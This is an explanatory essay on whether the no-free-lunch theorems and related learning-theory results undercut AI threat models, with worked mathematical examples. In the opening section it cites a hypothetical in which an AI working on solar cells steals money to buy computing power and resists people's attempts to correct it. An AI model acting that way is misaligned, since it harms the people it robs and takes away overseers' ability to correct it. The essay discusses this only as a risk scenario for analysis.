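# Do formal limits on learning undercut AI threat models built on general agents?

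## What is the argument from formal limits, and what does it target?

The argument from formal limits is an objection to fears about general artificial intelligence (AI) agents. Its proponents start from mathematical results about learning, above all the "no free lunch" theorems, under which every learning method performs equally well on average across all possible problems. They infer that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible or that the concept is incoherent, and some conclude that fears of a general AI agent are based on a mistake. The argument dates back to at least 2017, and several prominent AI researchers have made it.

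### Learners, agents and threat models

A learner is a procedure that turns data into predictions or actions. Data alone never settle what a learner should predict, because any finite set of observations fits many incompatible explanations. Whatever makes the learner prefer some explanations over others is its inductive bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with coin flips in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The crudest predictor gives heads a probability of 0.73 on every flip, whatever it has seen. A better one follows Laplace's rule of succession: after M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads in a row, tails still has a 1 in 6 chance. This rule adapts to a coin with any degree of bias. But it ignores the order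 of heads and tails, so after HTHTHTHT it gives 50-50 odds, where a person would expect another head. The person's extra bias towards patterns in time helps only if alternating sequences tend to keep alternating. A predictor that treated every possible sequence as equally likely would have no such preference, and would still put the next flip at 50-50 after a thousand heads in a row.

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some outcome. A chess program that searches ahead for a checkmate is goal-directed, though only on the board. A threat model is an explicit causal account of how AI leads to serious harm, including the capabilities that the account assumes.

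People worry about general agents because they combine goals with broad knowledge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Response to Blake Richards*. An AI system trying to invent a better solar cell realises that more computing power would speed up its simulations, that computing power costs money, and that it could steal the money. A system with the same goal that knew only semiconductor physics would never think of the theft. A system that also understood finance, computer security and human behaviour might, and money and computing power would help it with almost any other goal too. It might also foresee that people would try to stop it. If its goals were wrong, people would then have to correct a system that was good at resisting correction.

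### Three grades of generality

Much of the dispute turns on what "general" means, and it helps to separate three grades.

Universal generality is competence on every logically possible problem or, in a weaker form, on every computable one. The usual example of the weaker form is Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that can learn any sequence a compact computer program could generate. Nobody can build it because no computer, however powerful, could run it.

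Broad generality is competence, or the ability to become competent, at most problems that arise in the actual world, including those humans handle. Humans are the usual example. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described AGI at this level of generality in Davos in January 2026. He defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, up to those of the greatest scientists and artists, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

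Domain competence is high skill in one bounded field. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself for three days and became far better than any human player, but it could do nothing else.

The gap between broad and universal generality is much larger than the everyday use of the words suggests. Yudkowsky points out that humans can work on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to remain a guide. Human intelligence would stop working in a universe where each measurement of the electron's charge was unrelated to the previous one. Unlike broad generality, universal generality in its strong form requires success even in that universe.

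### Who has made the argument

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network library, made the argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI builds a better successor, which builds a better one still, until AI far surpasses human intelligence. Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that we know this "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. He took the theorem to state that no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that humans are specialised in being human just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. The essay's other arguments, such as that human intelligence depends on a surrounding culture,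 do not rely on the theorem.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described the theorem as the trivial statement that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, and thought it a bad sign that anyone would draw conclusions about AI from it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel nonetheless used the same idea in 2017, writing that "Superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches" (quoted in Scaruffi's *Intelligence is not Artificial*). Hoel argued from biology that a mutation that fits an organism to one environment makes it less fit for others, and that intelligence involves the same kind of trade-off.

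Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University and Mila, gave the most careful statement of this argument in a 2022 interview on Michaël Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View*. He credited the point to the neural network researcher Yann LeCun. Richards said the no-free-lunch theorem implies that any learning algorithm will be either good at some things and bad at others, or mediocre at everything. On this argument, AGI is mathematically impossible if it means a system "literally good at anything".

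Richards then qualified this heavily. The theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody would want a machine to perform. For the tasks people do care about, "we don't have a mathematical proof". He called humans a proof of concept for intelligence at the human level of generality, and he did not rule out a system somewhat more general than that. But he did not expect a single system to fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a visit from one's grandmother. That forecast may be right, but the theorem does not support it, as he acknowledges, because it concerns useful tasks rather than all possible ones.

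LeCun made the argument more bluntly in December 2025 on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts his remarks and Hassabis's reply. LeCun said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, and that humans only seem general to themselves. As evidence, he said that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore a large tree of moves. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted the practical lesson of no free lunch, that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the problems it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models approximate such an architecture.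 On chess, he found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

Hassabis's distinction is sound, but his appeal to what a system could learn "in theory" is weaker than it looks, because no real learner has unlimited time, memory or data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) makes this objection. A defender of AGI doesn't need the theoretical claim, because it is enough that a finite system can cover most real-world problems.

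LeCun is closer to Hassabis on that point than their quarrel suggests. In an interview with James Manyika of Google, published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he again cites no free lunch, this time for the claim that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and adds, "So it's the word general that I just don't agree with." The post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes the same two views in slides from one of his talks at MIT, and remarks that machines that surpass humans wherever humans are intelligent would meet most people's definition of AGI. LeCun does reject the idea that AI will try to take over, but he does so because he thinks intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. That claim is about goals and does not depend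 on the no-free-lunch theorems.

The two men also disagree about how near such machines are, and again neither bases his argument on the theorems. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that Hassabis considers AGI possible within five years, while LeCun denies that current language models are intelligent at all, because he defines intelligence as what a system does when it meets a new problem without prior training.

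### The argument in premises

Few of these authors set out every step from the theorem to the conclusion about risk. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, outlines the inference: the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible, so worries about AGI are overblown. With the missing step added, the argument runs as follows.

1. No learner is good at everything.
2. The threat models assume an agent that is good at everything.
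3. Therefore the threat models describe something that cannot exist, and they fail.

The conclusion follows only if "everything" has the same meaning in both premises. If it means every logically possible problem, the theorems support premise 1, but premise 2 becomes doubtful, because an agent can steal money to buy computing power without any skill at predicting patternless sequences. If it means most of what humans can do, premise 2 fairly describes at least some threat models, but the theorems no longer prove premise 1. Byrnes makes the same point about the word "general", which he wants to read as "not specific" (as in "in general, Boston has nice weather") and not as "universal" (as in a general proof of a theorem).

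A defender could still repair the argument by finding a different formal result that limits learners on realistic problems as well as on all possible ones, or by showing that some threat model implicitly relies on an agent with no weaknesses at all. Both possibilities need checking against the actual theorems and threat models.

Even if repaired, the argument would apply only to threat models in which a single broadly capable agent gets out of control, not to those in which people misuse a system that is very good at one thing. Richards himself said he feared human misuse of AI far more than an AI that does harm of its own accord.

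In a weaker version of the argument, broad generality is possible, but a system that spreads finite computing power, data and memory over many tasks will do worse on each than a system that concentrates them on one. Buyers will choose the better system for each job, so they will mostly use specialists, and the single general agent of the threat models will be rare or never get built. Richards relied on this version when he predicted separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation. He cited Gato, a single DeepMind network that had learned many different tasks in 2022. As he read its developers' data, training in the same domain as a new task led to better transfer than training on everything. Goldfeder and colleagues defend a version of the same view.

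The weaker version is more serious because it doesn't depend on bizarre problems. It is also an empirical claim, so experiments and markets could provide evidence against it. The Gato comparison is weak evidence by itself, because when the amount of training data is fixed, data that is more relevant to the task will nearly always help more. Even a firm result in favour of specialists would not be enough to undercut the threat models, since someone may still pay for a general agent that costs more, and a threat model may need only a few such agents to exist.

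Byrnes questions whether the choice between specialists and generalists is a real one. A competent person who knows nothing about protein folding, if asked to predict a protein's structure, will download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for that task. If AlphaFold did not exist, an exceptionally able person might read the literature and try to invent it. Byrnes locates generality in the skill of working out what sort of system would do a job and then building it, much of which carries over between tasks as different as folding proteins and directing traffic. He imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann a laboratory, a computing cluster and thirty years for each problem in turn, and finds it plausible, though not certain, that von Neumann would succeed at several. An agent of this type would lose to the specialist at the specialist's own task and would use the specialist as a tool. The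 thought experiment shows that an abundance of good specialists is no evidence against such an agent, though it does not show that anyone can build one.

### Would the argument rule out humans?

Critics usually reply first that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out humans. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to every learner, including brains. Yet humans live on every continent, have walked on the Moon and have built nuclear weapons, so the theorems do not rule out the kind of competence that makes a species powerful. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Chollet's octopus example. He argues that being human is a far more general problem than being an octopus, which is why only humans have left the planet.

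LeCun and his co-authors accept the first half of this but deny that humans are general. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans. This is defensible as a point about vocabulary, but it preserves premise 1 by giving up premise 2. If humans count as specialists, then the threat models require only an artificial specialist of the human type, and whether anyone calls it general makes no difference to the danger.

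So the reply succeeds against the claim of impossibility, but not against the weaker version of the argument. The human brain shows that broad generality can exist in a physical system, but it doesn't show that current machine learning methods will produce it, or what resources that would take. A single human is also not a danger to humanity, and these threat models assume something more capable. Byrnes adds copying, teamwork and speed (he thinks an AI could eventually run a hundred times faster than a human mind). Those are reasonable extrapolations, but the example of humans does not establish them.

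Another difficulty with using humans as the example is that no living person could build a smartphone from scratch. The breadth of skill that put people on the Moon belongs to societies of specialists who divide the work and teach their successors, and it is less clear how much of it belongs to any one mind. One answer is that people specialise because their brains are small and their lives short, and that a machine with twice the capacity could master two professions where a person masters one. Byrnes goes further and would count a system that calls on many specialised AIs, and builds new ones when it needs them, as a single AGI. Richards had raised the same possibility and wondered whether the name would fit. Whether such a collection would act towards one end matters more than what it is called. Human societies sometimes do and often do not, and the no-free-lunch theorems have no bearing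 on whether a collection of AIs would.

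## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

"No free lunch" refers to a family of theorems, and people who cite it in debates about AGI do not all mean the same one. Aaronson described a theorem about search, while Richards relied on one about learning. Some versions concern a learner's average score over all problems, and others its worst case. The theorems rest on different assumptions, which determine how relevant each one is to AI.

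### The average over every labelling

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves the version about learning. It covers supervised learning, where a learner studies some inputs with their correct labels and then predicts the labels of other inputs. When there are two possible labels, every learner gets 50% of its predictions right on average. The result assumes that the score covers only inputs absent from the training data, that the average weights every possible labelling of the inputs equally, and that every wrong label counts equally.

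Suppose there are four inputs, A, B, C and D, each labelled 0 or 1. There are 2^4 = 16 possible functions from inputs to labels. If the learner sees that A and B are both labelled 1, four of these functions fit what it has seen, one for each way of labelling C and D. The table shows how many of the two unseen labels each of three rules gets right.

| True labels of C and D | "Same as before" (predicts 1, 1) | "Opposite of before" (predicts 0, 0) | "Zero, then one" (predicts 0, 1) |
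|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only other possible prediction, 1 then 0, also averages one out of two. The same count holds if A and B have other labels, even if the rule changes its predictions in response. So over all 16 functions, every rule gets both unseen labels right on 4, one right on 8 and neither right on 4.

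This is because, if all 16 functions count equally, C is equally likely to have either label, whatever the labels of A and B. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) cites a reconstruction by Rao and colleagues that reduces the whole theorem to this point. The coin predictor still gives even odds after a thousand heads for the same reason, since under its assumptions past flips carry no information about the next one.

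The other two assumptions matter as well. If the score included A and B, a learner that memorised them would average 75% over the four inputs, while one that ignored its data would average 50%. If the penalty were the squared distance from the true label, a learner that always predicted ½ would incur a penalty of ¼ each time, while one that predicted 0 or 1 would average ½. But in both cases, the learner with the better score would still have learned nothing about C or D.

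### The version for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for algorithms that search a set of candidate points for the best one. The algorithm picks a point, evaluates it, uses the result to choose another point, and so on. Computer scientists call this black-box search because the algorithm has no information about the problem except the values of the points it has tried. Wolpert and Macready assume that the numbers of points and possible values are finite, and they count only visits to new points.

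Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as a formula. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of steps m, any performance measure c and any score k:

Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Here f is a problem, which assigns a value to every point, and the sum runs over all such problems. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a has found on f after m steps. δ equals 1 if the algorithm's score is k and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the problems on which an algorithm scores k, and the two counts are always equal. An algorithm that climbs towards higher values therefore finds the highest point no faster, on average over all problems, than one that moves towards lower values.

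According to Igel and Toussaint, an algorithm needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) steps to hit one of the n best points in a space of |X| points. With a million points and a single best one, every algorithm needs about 500,000 steps on average. This is what Aaronson meant when he said that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances.

The theorem ignores running time and does not cover methods such as branch and bound, which use the known structure of partial solutions. It also depends on finiteness. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the result fails for functions on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. This failure has limited practical importance because a digital computer handles only finitely many values.

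Wolpert and Macready also point out that two algorithms can have equal averages even if the first beats the second by a wide margin on a few problems and loses by a narrow margin on many. Someone who cares most about avoiding disasters could then have a reason to prefer the first algorithm.

### When does the equality hold?

No practitioner faces all possible problems, but all search algorithms can also perform equally on some smaller sets of problems. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition for this, which Igel and Toussaint call the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem. If every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on that set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the values assigned to the points of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set.

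Suppose a search over the four inputs from before aims to find a point with the value 1. The four functions with exactly one such point form a closed set, because shuffling the points only moves the 1. Every search order therefore takes 2.5 steps on average across them. Without the function whose 1 is at D, the set is no longer closed, because a shuffle could move a 1 to D. An algorithm that tries A, B and C in turn now takes 2 steps on average, and one that tries D first takes 3.

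Closed sets are very rare. When functions take only the values 0 and 1, shuffling preserves only the number of 1s, so a closed set must contain either all the functions with a given number of 1s or none of them. With eight inputs, there are nine such groups (from no 1s to eight), which gives 2^9 − 1 = 511 non-empty closed sets. But there are 256 functions on eight inputs, which gives 2^256 − 1 non-empty sets of functions. A set picked at random from these has about a 4 in 10^75 chance of being closed.

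This count would mean little if the problems people face formed one of the rare closed sets, so Igel and Toussaint add a more useful argument. Most real search spaces have neighbouring points, and most real problems limit how much the objective function can change between neighbours. Any such limit breaks closure if it is smaller than the function's full range. For example, two places a metre apart on Earth never differ in altitude by the height of Everest, but some would on many maps with the altitudes shuffled.

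Igel and Toussaint also extend the result to problems that are not equally likely. All algorithms are then equal only if every problem is exactly as likely as each of its shuffled versions. For example, a real map would have to be as common as a scrambled one. If this condition fails, some algorithms do better than others by some measure, but we can't tell from this result which ones or by how much. They call this the possibility of a "free appetizer".

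### Random labels and Kolmogorov complexity

The 16-function example is too small to show what a typical function looks like. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) uses Kolmogorov complexity to describe larger cases. The Kolmogorov complexity of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that outputs them is much shorter than one that stores the whole list.

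A counting argument shows that nearly all strings can't be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of n−k bits or fewer, and each program outputs at most one string. The chance that a random string can be shortened by k bits or more is therefore at most 2^(1−k). When k is 20, that is fewer than two strings in a million.

Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own (their Theorem 3.1). Take n data points and give each a random label from C classes, all equally likely. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

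CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

CE(p) is the classifier's cross-entropy on the data, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the correct labels lower probabilities. Guessing at random gives a cross-entropy of ln C. K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

The formula works because a good classifier can be used to compress labels. Instead of storing every label, one can store the classifier and a list of corrections. Random labels cannot be compressed, so the classifier must be at least as long as the corrections it saves. For a million random binary labels, a classifier 100,000 bits long cannot get its cross-entropy below about 0.62, compared with about 0.69 for random guessing. It would reach 0.62 by memorising 100,000 of the labels and guessing the rest. If the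 amount of data grows and the classifier stays the same size, this advantage shrinks towards zero.

Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one covers the training data as well as unseen inputs. On a large enough set of random labels, no classifier of limited size can even fit the data it has, let alone predict new data. The theorem also shows that the uniform average describes what Rao and colleagues, quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, called "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". All learners are equally good in such a universe, which is unsurprising. Real data may be quite different, and in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments real data sets compressed well.

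### The worst case

The obvious reply to Wolpert's theorem is to reject the uniform average. That doesn't dispose of the whole family, because one member does without it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, prove the following. Take any learner that assigns one of two labels to inputs from a set X, and let it train on m examples, where m is less than half the number of inputs in X. Then there is a task on which

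1. some function labels every input correctly, and
2. with probability at least 1/7, the learner's error rate is at least 1/8.

Another learner, which outputs the correct function whatever data it sees, solves the task perfectly. The condition on m is easy to meet. Even black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels give 2^100 possible inputs, far more than any training set could cover.

Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a short proof. In it, a coin flip determines each input's label, and all inputs are equally likely. The training data cover at most half of the inputs, so a test input is new to the learner at least half the time. On a new input, the learner is wrong half the time, so its expected error, averaged over the coin flips, is at least 1/4. An average cannot exceed the highest value in it, so at least one labelling gives an expected error of 1/4 or more.

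The constants 1/8 and 1/7 follow from this. If the probability of an error of at least 1/8 were below 1/7, the expected error would be below (6/7 × 1/8) + (1/7 × 1), which is exactly 1/4. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) gives the theorem and its proof in a form that a computer can check.

The lower bound on the expected error rises as the input space grows, so the result is stronger than the constants 1/8 and 1/7 suggest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that with at least k times as many inputs as training examples, the worst-case expected error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). For k = 10 that is 45%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

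The theorem shows that each learner has a bad task, but not how common such tasks are or whether anyone will ever meet one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend avoiding bad tasks by using prior knowledge, which in their framework means that the learner considers only some of the possible functions. Suppose a learner knows that the label changes once along a line, at an unknown threshold. It still has infinitely many candidate functions, but with 74 examples it can achieve an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, however the inputs are distributed. No such guarantee is possible for a learner that treats every function as a candidate.

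### What the theorems say about justification

Wolpert did not intend his theorem as a description of the real world. In a passage from the 1996 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he stressed that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world". In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he repeats that the theorems are not an argument for a uniform distribution over problems, and he treats that distribution as a tool for proving other results.

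The central result is a formula for how well a search algorithm does. It uses two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible problem. The first list gives the probability that each problem comes up, and the second gives the chance that the algorithm reaches a certain score on it. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives the overall chance of that score. An algorithm therefore does well if it is strong on the problems that are likely to come up, or, in Wolpert's term, "aligned" with them.

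Wolpert concludes that good performance always depends on an assumption about the world, and that "the world is not uniformly random" is too weak an assumption, because there are many ways to be non-uniform and they favour different algorithms. He also proves that all algorithms have the same average performance over all probability distributions on problems.

Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners. A scientist holds back part of the data, tests each learner on it and picks the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Wolpert's theorem implies that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many labellings as it loses on, when each labelling is weighted by the margin of the win or loss. No sensible scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but Wolpert says that nobody has expressed the assumption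 behind this preference mathematically.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert places the burden of proof on the wrong side, because giving every labelling equal weight is itself a strong assumption that he has not defended. Averaging over distributions doesn't remove the problem, since that average also needs equal weights. The uniform distribution is an extreme opinion about the world rather than a neutral starting point. They cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who observed that anyone who applies it to infinite sequences of 0s and 1s is certain in advance that no computer program could generate the sequence.

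They also argue that the theorems apply to a peculiar notion of a learning algorithm, as a fixed rule whose only input is data. Many standard methods also take a model, which is a set of candidate hypotheses that the user supplies. The simplest such method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln N / (2n)), where N is the number of candidates and n the number of examples. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points, whatever the true distribution of the data. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most mistakes, tends towards the worst candidate in the model. So there is a provable reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation to its opposite, relative to a given model.

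Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind count errors on inputs the learner has already seen. He also objects that they hold the true labelling fixed and average over possible data sets, although in practice people know the data and not the labelling. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that including the inputs already seen often makes little difference to the error in practice. But they concede that their guarantee means little if the model is bad, and that the choice of model needs its own justification. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also concedes that every model is a poor one in some situations, so no model has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that their division between method and model is harder to draw for deep neural networks, which matter most in current AI.

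Their account seems the better explanation of why ordinary machine learning is reasonable. But the dispute matters less to the argument about general AI than it appears to, because both sides are asking what a person can justify before making assumptions about the world. A system's competence depends on whether its inductive bias in fact suits the problems it meets. A system can have a suitable bias even if nobody can prove in advance that it does, as was the case with the human brain.

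### What follows about generality

The theorems rule out universal generality. The worst-case theorem is enough to rule out its strong form, which is competence on every logically possible problem. It shows that every learner whose training data cover less than half of the possible inputs fails on some task that another learner can solve.

The weaker form, competence on every computable problem, is also impossible for any learner that a computer could run. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the program at every step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program is wrong every time, but the sequence is computable, and a second program that runs the first and flips its answers predicts it perfectly. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem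 only because no computer can run it.

Hassabis remarked that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable. Putnam's proof shows that this is wrong if he meant that one fixed program can do so, but it does not contradict him if he meant that for each computable problem, some sufficiently large version of the architecture would succeed.

A learner does not always have to lose breadth in one place to gain it in another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by Belot showing that, for every computable learner that predicts infinite sequences, there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases, so no learner is best in that setting. Wolpert mentions other exceptions, including free lunches in coevolution.

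Even where the equal-average theorem applies, a learner can do very well on some functions while averaging only slightly below chance on the rest. Suppose there are 30 inputs with binary labels, and a learner sees the labels of 20 of them. There are 2^30 possible functions, about a billion. For each of the 2^20 ways of labelling the training inputs, a deterministic learner makes one set of predictions for the remaining ten, and exactly one function with those training labels matches all ten predictions. Every deterministic learner therefore gets every unseen label right on exactly 2^20 functions, about a million. Since its average over all functions must be 50%, it averages 49.95% on the others.

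So a good learner and a useless one are perfect on equally many functions, and they differ only in which functions those are. If the million functions that one learner gets right include every real-world problem, that learner will never make a mistake in practice. In exchange, it loses a twentieth of a percentage point of accuracy on functions that nobody meets, nearly all of which have no pattern to find.

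Richards's claim that no learner is good at everything is therefore correct for the set of all possible problems but, as he acknowledged, unproven for the far smaller set that humans handle. The theorems also do not show that a single learner can cover most of that smaller set. Whether one can depends on how much structure real problems share, which cannot be determined by averaging over all labellings.

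## Can one learner do well across the problems the world actually poses?

A learner can use the same bias across many fields if the fields have enough in common. The usual candidate for this common feature is simplicity. If most regularities in the world have short descriptions, a weak preference for simple explanations will help with photographs, speech and planetary orbits alike. A learner that relies only on this preference will do worse than specialists at first, but there is a mathematical limit on how much worse. The evidence on whether real problems are simple in the required way is mixed.

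### A ladder of predictors

In his 2017 reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky ranks four predictors of coin flips by generality: a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, Laplace's rule of succession, a human, and Solomonoff induction. The standard measure for comparing them is log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the actual outcome has a loss of −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit if p was ½, 2 bits if p was ¼, and zero if the predictor was certain and correct.

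The table gives total losses over 1,000 flips, assuming each coin lands heads exactly as often as expected. Humans do not state exact probabilities, so a crude pattern-seeker stands in for the human. It puts half its initial weight on Laplace's rule and divides the other half equally among all blocks of up to eight flips, each repeated forever.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Fair coin | HTT repeated |
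|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50-50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 0.73 | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 | 1,410 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 372 | 1,005 | 924 |
| Pattern-seeker | 847 | 373 | 1,006 | under 10 |

The 0.73 rule is the best possible predictor for its own coin, but it beats Laplace's rule there by only 5 bits. As Yudkowsky notes, Laplace's rule gets to around 3/4 within a dozen flips and close to 0.73 after a couple of hundred, so the 0.73 rule's early advantage matters only if the first few flips are very important. On the coin with 7% heads, the 0.73 rule loses about 1,400 bits more than Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule fails on HTTHTTHTT, where it settles on a one-third chance of heads and never improves. A human spots the repetition, and so does the pattern-seeker, though this ability adds 1 bit to its loss on each of the other coins.

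Solomonoff induction is the most general of these learners. It considers every pattern that a program can generate and halves a pattern's initial weight for each extra bit in the program. The drawback of this breadth is that it would do slightly worse than 50-50 guessing in a universe where compressible sequences were rarer than chance would produce.

Built-in expertise need not make a learner rigid. Yudkowsky describes a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. It gives heads a probability of 73/100 on the first flip, just as the specialist does, but a long enough run of tails will still change its prediction. He suggests that the part of the human brain that controls movement might be like this, with a head start on human bodies but some ability to learn others. (He also allows that it might be like the fixed rule.)

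### What breadth costs

The single bit that the pattern-seeker loses to Laplace's rule is an instance of a general result, which *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves in one line. The result concerns a learner that averages the predictions of N specialists, with equal weights at first. After each outcome, the learner multiplies each specialist's weight by the probability that specialist gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Specialists that predict badly soon have almost no influence.

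Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that specialist i gives to the whole observed sequence x. The mixture then gives x the probability

ξ(x) = (1/N) × (μ₁(x) + … + μ_N(x)) ≥ (1/N) × μᵢ(x)

because none of the terms in the sum is negative. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of specialist i + log₂ N.

This holds for every specialist, including the best. Over the entire sequence, however long it is, a mixture of a million specialists loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them, and a mixture of a trillion loses at most 40 more. If one of the million specialists is always right and always certain, the mixture makes at most 19 wrong guesses, because each wrong guess means it gave the correct answer a probability of ½ or less and so lost at least 1 bit.

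A general learner also has to move between domains, and different specialists may be best in different domains. The same inequality covers this case if we count every schedule of specialists as a specialist. Suppose a million binary predictions fall into ten stretches, each with a different best specialist out of the million. Specifying the ten specialists takes about 200 bits and specifying the nine switch points takes about 160, so the mixture of all schedules loses at most about 360 bits more than the best schedule. Guessing at random would lose a million bits.

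The guarantee weakens substantially as the pool approaches every possibility. A pool with one specialist for each possible sequence of n flips has 2ⁿ members, so the bound allows a loss of n bits, the same as 50-50 guessing. This is the no-free-lunch situation again. A learner can still be very general with a pool of more than a million specialists but far fewer than 2ⁿ.

These bounds cover errors but not computation. The mixture has to run all million specialists at every step, and someone has to build them first. The bounds are also relative to how well the specialists do, so if every specialist in the pool is bad at a problem, the mixture will be too. And errors of the same measured size count equally, although in practice one of 19 wrong guesses might be fatal.

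### Solomonoff's error bound

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal needs no ready-made pool of specialists. Solomonoff induction is in effect a mixture over all computable probability distributions, where each distribution μ has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)) and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ in bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that the inequality also holds for unequal weights, with −log₂ of the specialist's weight in place of log₂ N. So the total loss from not knowing μ in advance is at most about K(μ) bits.

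For a sequence α with no randomness in it, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the bound as

Σₜ (1 − M(αₜ | α₁ … αₜ₋₁)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2

where M is Solomonoff's predictor and the sum runs over all time steps. Each term is the probability that M gave to the wrong symbols. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, these probabilities add up to at most 693 over an infinite future, so they must shrink towards zero.

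Solomonoff proved a version for random sequences in 1978. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) states it for two possible outcomes: the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most ½ K(μ) ln 2. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. On average, the predictor will then be off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times, after which its predictions are close to those of someone who knew μ from the start.

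The guarantee for Solomonoff induction is weaker than the one for a mixture over a million specialists. A realistic specialist might need a program millions of bits long, and the bound would then allow millions of errors. Solomonoff induction has to learn the specialist's knowledge from the data, while the mixture only has to learn which specialists predict well.

The bound also makes precise the idea that problems share structure. When a learner faces two domains in turn, the relevant complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that covers both. Suppose each domain needs a million bits, of which 800,000 are the same in both. The total is then 1.2 million bits instead of 2 million, and a learner that has mastered one domain needs only 200,000 more for the other. If the domains have nothing in common, one learner can still master both, but its experience in one will not help it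 in the other.

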